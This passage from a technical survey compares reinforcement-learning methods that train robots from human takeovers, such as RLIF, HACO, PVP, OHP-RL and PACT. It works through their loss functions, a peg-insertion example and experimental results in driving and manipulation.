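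The arm took ten actions per second, so the penalized action came only a tenth of a second before the operator touched the mouse. Any delay in the operator's reaction would mean the real mistake came earlier, and the critic would have to propagate the penalty back to it.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether a rule based on the quality of the robot's latest action could predict when their eight participants took over. On data held back for testing, 11.4% of the takeovers it predicted were real, and it predicted 44.9% of the real ones. Random guessing at the participants' average rate scored 8.4% on both measures, while a rule based on stalled progress scored 17.5% and 60.6%. The action-based rule is therefore only weakly informative about when people take over, and the simulated operator in RLIF is probably a poor model of real people.

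They also had four people supervise RLIF on two simulated tasks, for 8,000 and 12,000 steps. RLIF learned neither task in that time. The number of steps alone can't explain the difference from the peg experiment, which ran for at most 12,000 steps (20 minutes at ten actions per second). The tasks, operators and training set-up were different, so the two results don't show how well RLIF works with people in general.

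### Later changes to the penalty

Pronovost and colleagues studied how far a takeover penalty determines a robot's policy. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ causes a takeover, and consider all the policies that keep takeovers to a minimum. There is only one such policy if the supervisor objects to every departure from the best action, but there are a great many if the supervisor objects only to a single bad action in a single state. They measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true return between any two of these policies. A small difference means that avoiding takeovers is enough to do the task well.

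RLPD uses an entropy bonus, which favours varied actions, to choose among the remaining policies. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as the weight of this bonus approaches zero, the choice is the same as if every remaining action had a task reward of 0. The proof assumes that some policy can avoid takeovers altogether.

Their alternative, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses the policy that the robot had before the takeovers, $\pi_0$, to fill the gap. It maximizes

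$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\right]\right)\right]$$

The second term measures how far the new policy's choices differ from those of $\pi_0$, and $\omega$ sets its weight. If two policies are equally good at avoiding takeovers, the one closer to $\pi_0$ is preferred. In the peg episode, if $\pi_0$ already carries the peg to the hole, this term would penalise a policy that stops on the way.

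On a simulated lunar lander, RIFT landed successfully in 99% of trials and RLIF in about 62%. When the simulated supervisor missed 99% of the moments that called for a takeover, the rates fell to 95% and 20%. When takeovers came 32 steps late, RIFT stayed at 99% but RLIF fell to 1%. Unnecessary takeovers hurt RIFT more than missed or late ones did. When 99% of otherwise good landings would have triggered one, RIFT succeeded 61% of the time and RLIF 59%.

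These comparisons put RLIF at a disadvantage. The supervisor could only stop the episode, so RLIF had no corrective actions to learn from, and its dataset started empty, without the demonstrations that had helped in the original simulations. RIFT also depends on the task information built into $\pi_0$. When Pronovost and colleagues built a $\pi_0$ from the takeover signal alone, it succeeded nearly half the time and RIFT barely changed it.

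They also found a problem with how the software records an emergency stop. If the critic treats the stop as the true end of the task, its target for the last step is −1. If it treats the stop as a break in the recording, the target is $-1 + \gamma V(s')$, which includes the value of what could have followed. Treating the stop as the end therefore penalizes the robot twice, because the robot also loses all later rewards. This effect was so strong that the policy learned to avoid takeovers even when the takeover penalty was 0, and its success rate collapsed.

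Other recent methods keep a task reward and use the penalty as an extra. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, train a network to add corrections to the movements of a fixed imitation policy. They spread the penalty over the last three robot steps before a takeover:

$$\tilde{r}_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - 0.05 \times 0.6^i, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2$$

Here $t$ is the last step before the takeover. In the peg episode, the penalty is 0.05 at step 5, 0.03 at step 4 and 0.018 at step 3. Unlike in RLIF, the drift at step 4 has its own penalty, which remains even after the robot learns to escape at step 5. The drawback is that step 3, where nothing went wrong, also gets a small penalty.

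Only the first two takeovers in an episode are penalised, so the penalties add up to less than 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success. They still made a clear difference on a real peg task. The robot reached 100% success in 8 minutes with the penalty, whereas without it the robot reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. Training the robot to copy the person's corrections mattered more, since success was 20% without it. Iavorskaia and colleagues ran these tests only on the easier of their two peg tasks.

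In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) return to a penalty of −1 on the single step before a takeover and add a reward of 10 for success. They are concerned that people are inconsistent about when they step in. They asked two operators to watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would take over. More than half of the marked times differed by over a third of a second between viewings. The same action can therefore lead to a penalty on one occasion and not on another, and an average hides this variation.

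GAINS uses a critic that estimates the whole range of possible returns, and it picks actions by the lower part of that range. Suppose one action returns 10 half the time and −1 otherwise, while another always returns 4. The first has the higher average, at 4.5. But if the critic averages only the worst 70% of outcomes, the first action scores 2.1 and the second still scores 4, so the robot takes the second. On a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues report as 44% higher than RLIF. Replacing the critic with an ordinary one lowered the success rate. People chose when to step in, but a trained policy supplied the corrections, so the simulations tested inconsistent timing but not clumsy corrections.

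Papers agree less about where the penalty belongs. *UniIntervene* (2026) subtracts a cost for human interventions from the task reward, and *ROVE* (2026) moves the penalty to after the takeover has begun. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give a bonus for corrective actions, which creates the opposite credit problem. TD learning would carry a bonus at step 6 back to step 5 and raise the estimated value of jamming the peg. They prevent this with two critics. One learns only from the task reward and supplies the estimates of future value, while the other adds the bonus to the current step and guides the policy. In their tests, a single critic did worse as the bonus grew, but the two-critic version remained stable as the bonus varied from 0.01 to 0.5.

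## Giving the human's action a high value and the robot's a low one

While a person is steering, the robot's policy still proposes an action at each step. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) trains the critic on both the person's action and the robot's rejected one, which RLIF doesn't use. At each takeover step, the critic learns a value of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the robot's. TD learning then spreads these values to the other steps, without any task reward.

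PVP developed from HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), a driving method. HACO also gives the human's action a higher value than the robot's, but it does not set either value to a fixed number.

### HACO and its takeover cost

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a simulated car while a person sat ready to take the wheel. Their method has two critics. The first estimates a proxy value $Q$, which takes the place of the expected task reward. The second, $Q^{\text{int}}$, estimates the cost of the takeovers still to come. The policy maximizes

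$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\right]$$

The middle term is an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$. The proxy critic minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - Q(s,a)\right)^2 + g\left(Q(s,a^{\text{robot}}) - Q(s,a^{\text{person}})\right)\right]$$

Here $a$ is the action the car executed, and $g$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The first term is TD learning without a reward, so the target $y$ is the discounted value of the policy's next action, including the entropy bonus. The second term falls when the critic gives the person's action a higher value or the robot's a lower one.

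The proxy value alone would be misleading, because it describes a car that a person keeps rescuing. Driving towards the edge of the road can look good if a rescue always follows. HACO therefore adds a cost for causing a takeover:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a^{\text{robot}} \cdot a^{\text{person}}}{\lVert a^{\text{robot}} \rVert\, \lVert a^{\text{person}} \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two actions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, so the cost runs from 0 to 2. Suppose an action consists of steering and acceleration, and the car proposes (0.6, 0.8), steering right while speeding up. If the person steers right by the same amount but brakes, (0.6, −0.8), the similarity is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 and the cost is 1.28. If the person steers and accelerates half as much as the car proposed, (0.3, 0.4), the cost is 0, because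 the size of the actions doesn't affect it.

HACO applies this cost only at the first step of a takeover. In the peg episode, the robot proposes pressing down at step 6 while the person lifts, so the cost is 2, and steps 7 and 8 add nothing. RLIF puts its penalty one step earlier, on the action the robot executed.

Li and colleagues also tested a constant cost of 1 per takeover. People react late, so the car may already be correcting itself when they take over. A constant cost penalizes that correction, whereas the cosine cost is small if the car and the person are now steering the same way. In single test runs, the success rate was 0 both with the constant cost and with no cost.

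The second critic learns from the target $C + \gamma Q^{\text{int}}(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the logged next state that the person's action led to. If the critic assigns the cost to the rejected action, as the definition of $C$ implies, it also bases that action's future value on $s'$, even though that action didn't lead to $s'$.

HACO still worked well in its original tests. Training took 30,000 steps and about 50 minutes, with a human controlling the car for about 8,300 of those steps. The car then reached its destination in 83% of trials on 50 unseen maps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm with access to the task reward needed a million steps to reach 82%.

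### The two losses in PVP

HACO's developers saw several faults in it: the car drove jerkily, forgot skills it had learned, and struggled with manoeuvres that were rare but crucial. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, designed PVP to correct them. PVP has one proxy value and no separate takeover cost. At takeover steps, the critic minimizes

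$$J^{\text{PV}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a^{\text{person}}) - 1\right)^2 + \left(Q(s,a^{\text{robot}}) + 1\right)^2\right]$$

At all steps, it also minimizes the TD loss with the reward removed:

$$J^{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)^2\right]$$

Here $a$ is the executed action, which during a takeover is the person's action. A value of 0 everywhere would satisfy the TD loss alone, so all nonzero values come from the takeover labels and spread to the remaining steps through $J^{\text{TD}}$.

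The policy learns to choose actions that the critic values highly. If pressing down has a value of −1 at step 6 and lifting has a value of +1, training moves the policy away from pressing down and towards lifting. The weights in Sirius and IWR cannot move the policy away from an action. PVP also works with continuous steering, unlike Expert Intervention Learning.

PVP keeps two data buffers. The novice buffer holds the steps that the robot controlled, and the human buffer holds the takeover steps, with both the person's action and the robot's. Each training batch draws half its samples from each buffer. Suppose the robot has controlled 9,000 steps and the person 1,000. Uniform sampling, as in HACO, would fill only 10% of a batch with takeover steps, and this share would shrink as the robot improved. Peng and colleagues give the example of pulling away at the start of a drive, which is so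 brief that cars trained on unbalanced data sometimes forgot it even though the person had shown it several times. IWR also splits its training data equally, but it treats the robot's steps as examples to copy, while PVP uses them only to help spread the values.

Expanding the squares in $J^{\text{PV}}$ shows how PVP is related to conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for training a critic on recorded data:

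$$J^{\text{PV}} = \mathbb{E}\left[2\left(Q(s,a^{\text{robot}}) - Q(s,a^{\text{person}})\right) + Q(s,a^{\text{robot}})^2 + Q(s,a^{\text{person}})^2 + 2\right]$$

Critics tend to overestimate the values of actions that are missing from the data. According to the documentation of the software library d3rlpy, CQL counters this by lowering the values of actions the current policy would choose and raising the values of actions in the data. The first term in the expansion similarly lowers the value of the rejected action and raises that of the corrective action. HACO uses this difference without the squared terms, so it can keep falling as the two values move further apart. In PVP, the squared terms stop the values at −1 and +1.

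Peng and colleagues tested the change by putting the CQL loss into PVP. The success rate in the CARLA driving simulator dropped from 73% to 27%. The values grew much larger, and the values of executed and proposed actions became hard to tell apart. They argue that without a limit on the values, the critic also keeps raising the value of extreme movements, such as full steering, and the policy quickly learns them.

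### Why −1 can be a value but not a reward

The TD target, $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, requires the state that followed the action. This is an obstacle to the seemingly simpler method of giving the person's actions a reward of +1 and the rejected actions a reward of −1. At step 6, the log contains the state after lifting. The state after pressing down is unknown because the robot never did it, and going back to try it could be dangerous.

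Using the recorded state instead would give pressing down credit for the results of lifting. If the best action at step 7 has a value of 1, the target for pressing down at step 6 would be −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, which would make it look almost harmless. A value label avoids this problem because it is itself the target, so the critic needs no next state. The reward of +1 for the person's actions can be computed, but when Peng and colleagues tried it, the policy learned to provoke takeovers.

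Rewards also accumulate, so a longer takeover would produce a higher return. With a reward of +1 at each of steps 6 to 8, the return from step 6 would be at least 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. With value labels, each corrective action has a value of about 1 however long the takeover lasts.

The drawback is that the result is no longer a Q value in the usual sense. A true Q value of 0.9 in the peg task would mean that success is close. In PVP, a value near 1 means that a person chose this action or a similar one, however far away success was, so a clumsy correction gets the same +1 as a good one.

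### What happens to the mistake at step 5

In the peg episode, step 5 has no value label because the robot was in control when it jammed the peg, so the step's value comes only from TD learning. The numbers below are derived from the equations, not measured, and they assume that the critic has fitted the labels at step 6 exactly.

With the maximum in $J^{\text{TD}}$, the target for step 5 is 0.9 times the value of the best action at step 6, which is lifting, with a value of +1. Training therefore moves the critic's value for jamming the peg towards +0.9. Luo and colleagues label the same action −1.

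The maximum is easy to compute when there are only a few possible actions, and PVP uses it for small grid-world puzzles. For driving, Peng and colleagues built PVP on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, in which the action that the policy would choose next replaces the maximum. At first the policy would press down at step 6, which has a value of −1, so the target for step 5 is −0.9. Once the policy has learned to lift, the target becomes +0.9. For a policy that lifts with probability $p$ and otherwise presses down, the target is

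$$0.9\left[p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-1)\right] = 0.9(2p - 1)$$

This is −0.36 when $p = 0.3$ and positive when $p$ exceeds 0.5. TD3 also trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates (DI-engine's *TD3*), which lowers the target somewhat.

The table extends the calculation to earlier steps, assuming that the recorded action remains the preferred one at each of them.

| Step | What the robot does | RLIF return | PVP with the maximum | PVP with TD3, before learning to lift | PVP with TD3, after learning to lift |
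|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carries the peg | −0.59 | 0.53 | −0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3 | Carries the peg | −0.81 | 0.73 | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | Drifts left | −0.9 | 0.81 | −0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Jams the peg | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

The same takeover can therefore lead to opposite conclusions under RLIF and PVP. In PVP, the value of the previous action rises as the robot gets better at recovering from it. RLIF's indirect penalty on the drift at step 4 also shrinks as the robot learns to recover, but the drift's value can't rise above 0, and the −1 on step 5 stays in the data.

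The robot may avoid jamming the peg even with a positive value at step 5, because the policy compares the actions available in that state. The state is almost the same as at step 6, where pressing down has the label −1 and lifting has +1. A neural network tends to give similar values to similar states, so these labels can outweigh the TD target. The drift at step 4 has no such label nearby. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) criticises such methods for correcting the robot only in the state where the person steps in, so it can repeat the mistake in the following steps.

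The successful push at step 9 has no label either. If the software treats success as the end of the episode, there is no next value and no reward, so the target for the push is 0. The action that completes the task would then have a lower value than the corrections that made it possible.

### Results in simulated driving

The main experiments used MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic and obstacles, where the car had to reach its destination on 50 maps not used in training. In the runs below, people took over with a keyboard. The CARLA runs used a steering wheel, lasted 24,000 steps and tested the car in the town where it had trained.

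| Method | Steps under human control, MetaDrive | Success, MetaDrive | Success, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 of 51,000 | 4.5% | 47% |
| IWR | 35,800 of 45,000 | 46.5% | 60% |
| HACO | 19,200 of 40,000 | 13.9% | 40% |
| PVP without TD learning | 13,500 of 40,500 | 22.0% | Not reported |
| PVP | 14,600 of 40,000 | 85.7% | 73% |

PVP had the highest success rate in both simulators. In MetaDrive, where a run takes about an hour, it also needed far less human control than the earlier methods. However, the car crashed more often during training with PVP (about 77 times) than with IWR (52) or HG-DAgger (56).

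Removing TD learning cut PVP's success rate by almost three quarters, so labels at the takeover steps are not enough. PVP also needs the data from the car's own driving. In CARLA, success fell to 33% without the novice buffer, which stores that data, and also when the two buffers were unbalanced. Adding the simulator's task reward did not help; success rates were 75.5% in MetaDrive and 47% in CARLA.

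Peng and colleagues take these figures from each run's best checkpoint, as in the IWR experiments, which inflates the results, especially for methods whose performance fluctuates during training. They repeated the PVP experiments but give no spread for the other takeover methods or the altered versions of PVP, which suggests they ran each of those only once. Because different people were at the controls, a single run is weak evidence of how large the gap between two methods is.

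HACO's result in this comparison is particularly doubtful, because it scored only 13.9% when Peng and colleagues ran it again, but 83% in its own paper, close to PVP's 85.7%. The control device explains part of the difference. The original experiment used a steering wheel. In the new runs, HACO reached 35.5% with a wheel and 0% with a gamepad, while PVP reached 92% with a gamepad. Peng and colleagues noticed that people push a gamepad's stick to its limits, which produces extreme actions that HACO's unbounded values handle badly. But the new runs also used smaller training batches, a higher learning rate and a different setting for the conservative term. The comparison therefore shows that PVP is more robust to the choice of control device under these settings, but not that it beats a well-tuned HACO by 70 points.

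PVP's policy is also easier to supervise because it doesn't choose actions at random. HACO's policy is partly random, and people found it tiring to watch the car keep twitching. When Peng and colleagues added randomness back to PVP, the success rate in CARLA fell to 20%, and supervisors reported that the car suddenly swerved towards the roadside before they could react.

In a user study, five college students trained cars with the different methods in random order and rated each method from 1 to 5. All five had a driving licence and had played video games. For doing what the person intended, PVP scored 4.8, IWR 4.0, and HACO and HG-DAgger 3.0 each. For performance, PVP scored 4.8 and IWR came second with 3.7. For freedom from stress, PVP scored 4.7, IWR 4.5 and HACO 2.3, though the gap between PVP and IWR is negligible with only five people. The ratings support the claim that PVP is pleasant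 to work with.

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) extends PVP, again for simulated driving. It combines a version of PVP that learns a distribution of values with a second stage of ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What a poor operator does to the labels

Unlike RLIF, PVP relies on the person's actions being good, because it trains the critic to assign a value of +1 even to a bad correction. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and refer to an appendix on the harm caused by poor operators. The appendix contains a theorem but no experiment.

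The theorem concerns the number of unwanted actions during training, with later ones discounted. Let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which the person's own actions are unwanted, $\kappa$ the rate at which the robot takes unwanted actions that the person lets pass, and $\psi$ the intervention rate. The expected number is then at most

$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa = 0.02$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and the 37% intervention rate from the MetaDrive runs, the limit is 3.85. If the person's error rate $\epsilon$ rises to 0.2, the limit rises to 9.4. The limit applies only while the person and the robot share control. It does not bound how badly the policy drives alone after learning from poor corrections, which matters more for training.

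Inconsistent demonstrations can be as harmful as clumsy ones. Suppose a person turns left at an obstacle once, and another time takes over from a robot that was about to turn left in the same place. Turning left then has the labels +1 and −1 for the same state, and the squared loss is smallest at their average, 0. In the notes to the published code, metadriverse's *pvp*, the developers recommend that demonstrators in the grid-world puzzles always go round the room counterclockwise until the door appears. The network has no memory and its input covers only the nearby squares, so nothing in that input explains why a person would go one way this time and another way the next.

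### PVP on physical robots

Simulated cars don't have noisy cameras or delays in the remote control. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted PVP to two real machines, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a four-wheeled delivery robot from the company Coco Robotics. Their version, PVP4Real, keeps PVP's critic and adds behaviour cloning to the policy's loss:

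$$J(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[g \log \pi(a^{\text{person}} \mid s)\right]$$

The first term favours actions with a high proxy value. The second trains the policy to copy the person's actions during takeovers, as HG-DAgger does. In PVP, the policy learns about a correction only through the critic, which takes time to become accurate. The copying term lets the policy learn from the correction immediately and keeps its actions close to the person's.

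The delivery robot had to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using colour and depth images, without hitting obstacles or people. In a second task, both robots followed a walking person at a distance of about 4 metres. A separate program located the person in the camera image, and the policy received only the position and size of a box around the person. Neither robot had previous training on the tasks. Each run consisted of 2,000 steps at five steps per second, or about 7 minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including computation.

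For comparison, behaviour cloning trained on about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations. The table gives success rates over 20 trials of each test.

| Task and robot | Test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, delivery robot | Empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| | Fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| | Walking person | 45% | 90% |
| | Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Following, delivery robot | Straight line | 100% | 100% |
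| | Left curve | 60% | 80% |
| | Right curve | 60% | 100% |
| | Sudden stop | 45% | 85% |
| Following, Unitree Go2 | Straight line | 80% | 100% |
| | Left curve | 60% | 100% |
| | Right curve | 100% | 100% |
| | Sharp turn | 0% | 100% |
| | Sudden stop | 80% | 100% |

The most striking result is the sharp turn, which the person being followed never made during training. The cloned policy failed on it every time. Peng, Liu and Zhou explain that the person rarely leaves the camera's view in ordinary demonstrations, so the cloned policy has no examples of what to do when that happens. Under PVP4Real, the robot loses sight of the person through its own mistakes during training, and the operator then shows it how to recover.

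However, that explanation is about where the data comes from, so it would apply to HG-DAgger too. Behaviour cloning was the only comparison on the real robots, so the experiments don't separate the benefit of the value labels from the benefit of simply collecting corrections. They do show that the method can learn useful behaviour from camera images in a few minutes on real hardware.

A simulation in MetaDrive compared PVP4Real with more closely related methods, over eight runs each. PVP4Real completed the task more often than HACO and Expert Intervention Learning, with less help. Peng, Liu and Zhou report that its advantage over PVP is that it needs fewer takeovers. The supervisor was a trained policy that succeeded about 80% of the time, and it took over whenever its probability density for the robot's action was below 0.05. It therefore took over when actions were unlike its own, whether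 or not they were bad, so a policy that copies it will cause fewer takeovers. The advantage might not appear with a person who steps in only when something goes wrong.

Steering a mobile robot takes only two numbers, a forward speed and a turning speed. Robot arms have been harder to train. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an arm trained with a modified version of PVP pressed a bell in every trial but succeeded only about a third of the time on two more difficult tasks, while HACO almost always failed.

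## Treating a takeover as a choice between two actions

PVP gives good and clumsy corrections the same value. A more cautious approach is to infer from a takeover only that the person's action was better than the one the robot proposed in that state, without giving either action its own score.

### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1952, Bradley and Terry published a model that turns comparisons into numbers. Each option has a score $u$, and the probability that a person prefers action $a^+$ to action $a^-$ in state $s$ is

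$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid s) = \frac{e^{u(s,a^+)}}{e^{u(s,a^+)} + e^{u(s,a^-)}} = \sigma\left(u(s,a^+) - u(s,a^-)\right)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose lifting the peg has a score of 2 and pressing down has a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so a person would prefer lifting with probability 0.82. Scores of −8 and −9.5 give the same probability, so we can't tell from comparisons between these two actions whether lifting is good or only less bad than pressing down.

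Training fits the scores by minimizing $-\log P$ over the recorded choices. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.20 when the preferred action leads by 1.5, and 1.70 when it trails by 1.5. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly have little effect on training.

The model fits takeovers only roughly because it assumes that the person compared both actions. At steps 7 and 8, the person is busy steering and usually can't see what the policy proposes. It is also hard to learn from takeovers how much better one action is than the other. If lifting is chosen every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so the data doesn't limit the gap.

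Mo and colleagues note that early methods fit a reward function to comparisons and then trained a policy on it, while newer ones train the policy directly on the comparisons.

### OHP-RL and its gate

Mo and colleagues' own method is OHP-RL (Online Human Preference as Guidance in Reinforcement Learning). It combines comparisons with a task reward of 1 for success. Steps the robot controls go into one buffer, and takeover steps go into another, which stores the person's action, the robot's rejected action, the reward and the next state. Each training batch draws equally from both buffers.

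The critic learns by ordinary TD learning from the executed actions and the task reward. It never trains on a rejected action, so it doesn't need that action's unknown next state. The comparison instead acts on the policy, through an extra loss at takeover states:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \mathbb{E}\left[b(s)\left(\lVert \tilde{a} - a^{\text{person}} \rVert - \lVert \tilde{a} - a^{\text{robot}} \rVert\right)\right]$$

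Here $\tilde{a}$ is the action the current policy would choose, and $a^{\text{robot}}$ is the one the policy proposed during the takeover. The gate $b(s)$, a learned number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the policy's choice moves towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

Suppose vertical movements run from −1 (down) to 1 (up), the person lifted by 0.5, and the robot proposed pressing down by 0.5. If the policy now chooses −0.3, the bracket is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At +0.5, the bracket reaches its minimum of −1, so this loss avoids the runaway effect of a negative imitation weight. But the bracket is also −1 if the robot lifts by the full 1.0. The comparison therefore gives only the direction of the correction, and the size must come from the critic.

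The target for the gate comes from the critic:

$$b^*(s) = \sigma\left(Q(s,a^{\text{person}}) - Q(s,\tilde{a})\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with Q values as the scores. It uses the policy's current choice because the recorded proposal may come from a much older version of the policy. If the critic assigns a Q value of 0.8 to lifting and 0.2 to the policy's choice, the target is 0.65. If the policy has learned to lift equally well, the target drops to 0.5. If the only reward is a 1 at the end and we ignore the entropy bonus, Q values lie between 0 and 1, so the target always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and the critic can weaken the comparison but not remove it.

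A second loss has a larger effect. It moves the gate towards 0 in states from the robot's own buffer, so that human guidance doesn't spread to states where nobody gave any. If a state appears equally often in both buffers, the best value for the gate is half the target, or about 0.32 instead of 0.65.

### OHP-RL on a real arm

Mo and colleagues tested OHP-RL on a Franka arm, which an operator could override with a 3D mouse. The arm had to press a bell from above without tipping it over, push a ball, and pick up and move a sandbag that changes shape in the gripper. A classifier judged success from camera images. The table lists autonomous success rates after training.

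| Method | Press Bell | Push Ball | Move Sand Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| PVP, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |

HIL-SERL uses takeovers mainly as extra data for the critic, and SiLRI adds a term that keeps the policy close to the corrections. OHP-RL clearly leads only on Push Ball, though it was slower there than SiLRI (6.3 seconds compared with 4.5). The two are practically tied on the sandbag, since Mo and colleagues do not report the spread between training runs.

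They also altered PVP before testing it, using a smaller target value, 0.1, and applying it only at the first step of each takeover to limit how much it distorts the critic when rewards are sparse. The table is therefore weak evidence about how the original PVP would have performed.

On Press Bell, removing the reinforcement learning loss from the policy's training cut the success rate from 100% to 34%, so comparisons alone were not enough. Fixing the gate at 0.5 lowered it to 76%. Another version always set the gate's target to 0.5 at takeover states but still let the gate fall in the robot's own states. It succeeded every time and took 3.0 seconds, compared with 2.4 for the full method. On this task, reliability therefore depended on weakening the comparison where the robot managed alone, and the critic's judgement mainly made the movement faster.

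On the sandbag task, operators normally steered the arm back to a point near the right path. In another test, they only moved it to a safe region. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, and SiLRI's fell from 66% to 30%. A policy that copies these takeovers learns to retreat. OHP-RL's loss also pulls the policy towards the retreat, but the gate can weaken that pull if the critic scores another action higher. The result supports the weaker reading of takeovers, although the two methods differ in several ways and the test doesn't isolate the effect of how they treat takeovers.

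### When the critic disagrees with the person

If the critic values the robot's choice more than the person's, OHP-RL gives the comparison less weight. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, instead treat this disagreement as a sign that the critic is wrong. They have good reason to suspect this, because when a rescued episode succeeds, the robot's mistakes also get credit.

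Their method, PACT, measures the disagreement at the first step of a takeover, $h$:

$$D = \max\left(0,\; Q(s_h, a^{\text{robot}}) - Q(s_h, a^{\text{person}})\right)$$

It then lowers the TD targets for the robot's steps that led there:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1}, a') - \omega_t D$$

A separate network, trained on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, selects these steps. They begin when estimated progress drops and end when it recovers or the person takes over. The weight $\omega_t$ rises from 0.05 at the first selected step to 1 at the last.

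In the peg episode, suppose the network selects steps 4 and 5, and the critic assigns a value of 0.8 to pressing down and 0.6 to lifting. Then $D$ is 0.2, and PACT lowers the target by 0.2 at step 5 and by 0.01 at step 4. Once the critic assigns lifting the higher value, $D$ is 0 and the penalty disappears, although jamming the peg is still a mistake.

PACT also trains the policy to move towards the person's action and away from the robot's. On five real tasks with a different arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and an average intervention rate during training of 32.3%, compared with 47.1%. The gap in success rate was widest on the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where PACT reached 62.5% and HIL-SERL 10%. After 30 minutes on an insertion task, PACT succeeded 90% of the time. It reached 60% without the critic's correction and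 80% without the comparison in the policy's loss.

On the selected steps, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the observed return by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, depending on the task, while PACT's critic underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT therefore appears to overcorrect, but the observed return includes the benefit of the person's takeover, so it overstates what the robot's actions were worth. An estimate below it may be more accurate.

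### Carrying one comparison into predicted states

When a person steps in early, the robot never reaches the states its mistake would have led to, so it has no training data for them. It may still reach those states when it works alone. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), by Cai and colleagues, creates comparisons for these states.

In their driving experiments, the computer predicts where the car will go if it repeats its current action, and updates this prediction every ten steps, or about once a second. The supervisor sees the predicted path on the screen and decides whether to take over for the next ten steps. At each step of a takeover, the computer also predicts the next $L$ states the car would reach by repeating the action the policy proposes at that step. It then stores the person's action and the policy's action as a pair, using the same pair for the current state and each predicted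 state. With $L = 4$, each step produces five comparisons, so a ten-step takeover produces 50.

The policy minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \pi(a^{\text{person}} \mid \tilde{s}) - \beta \log \pi(a^{\text{robot}} \mid \tilde{s})\right) \quad \text{and} \quad -\log \pi(a^{\text{person}} \mid s)$$

The policy is trained with two losses. The first is the Bradley–Terry loss, in which an action's score is its log-probability times a constant $\beta$, set to 0.1. It applies to both current and predicted states, $\tilde{s}$. The second is behaviour cloning on the states the person drove through. Behaviour cloning is needed because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the ratio of the two actions' probabilities. A policy that chooses the person's action 40% of the time and the robot's 20% of the time has the same Bradley–Terry loss as one that chooses them 4% and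 2% of the time and does something else the other 94%.

The labels for predicted states are guesses, since the person never acted there. Suppose a car is heading for a parked truck and the supervisor steers gently to the left. Two steps further on, steering gently would still be better than driving straight ahead. Right behind the truck, the car needs to brake hard, so comparing gentle steering with driving straight is of little use. A larger $L$ covers more of the dangerous states but makes the labels less accurate.

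Cai and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on how much worse the policy's expected return, $J(\pi)$, can be than the person's:

$$J(\pi^{\text{person}}) - J(\pi) = O\left(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the policy's comparison loss minus the person's. The term $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how much the stored pairs differ from what the person and the robot would do in those states, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the states in the comparison data differ from those the policy visits. Increasing $L$ raises $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ and lowers $\delta_{\text{dist}}$.

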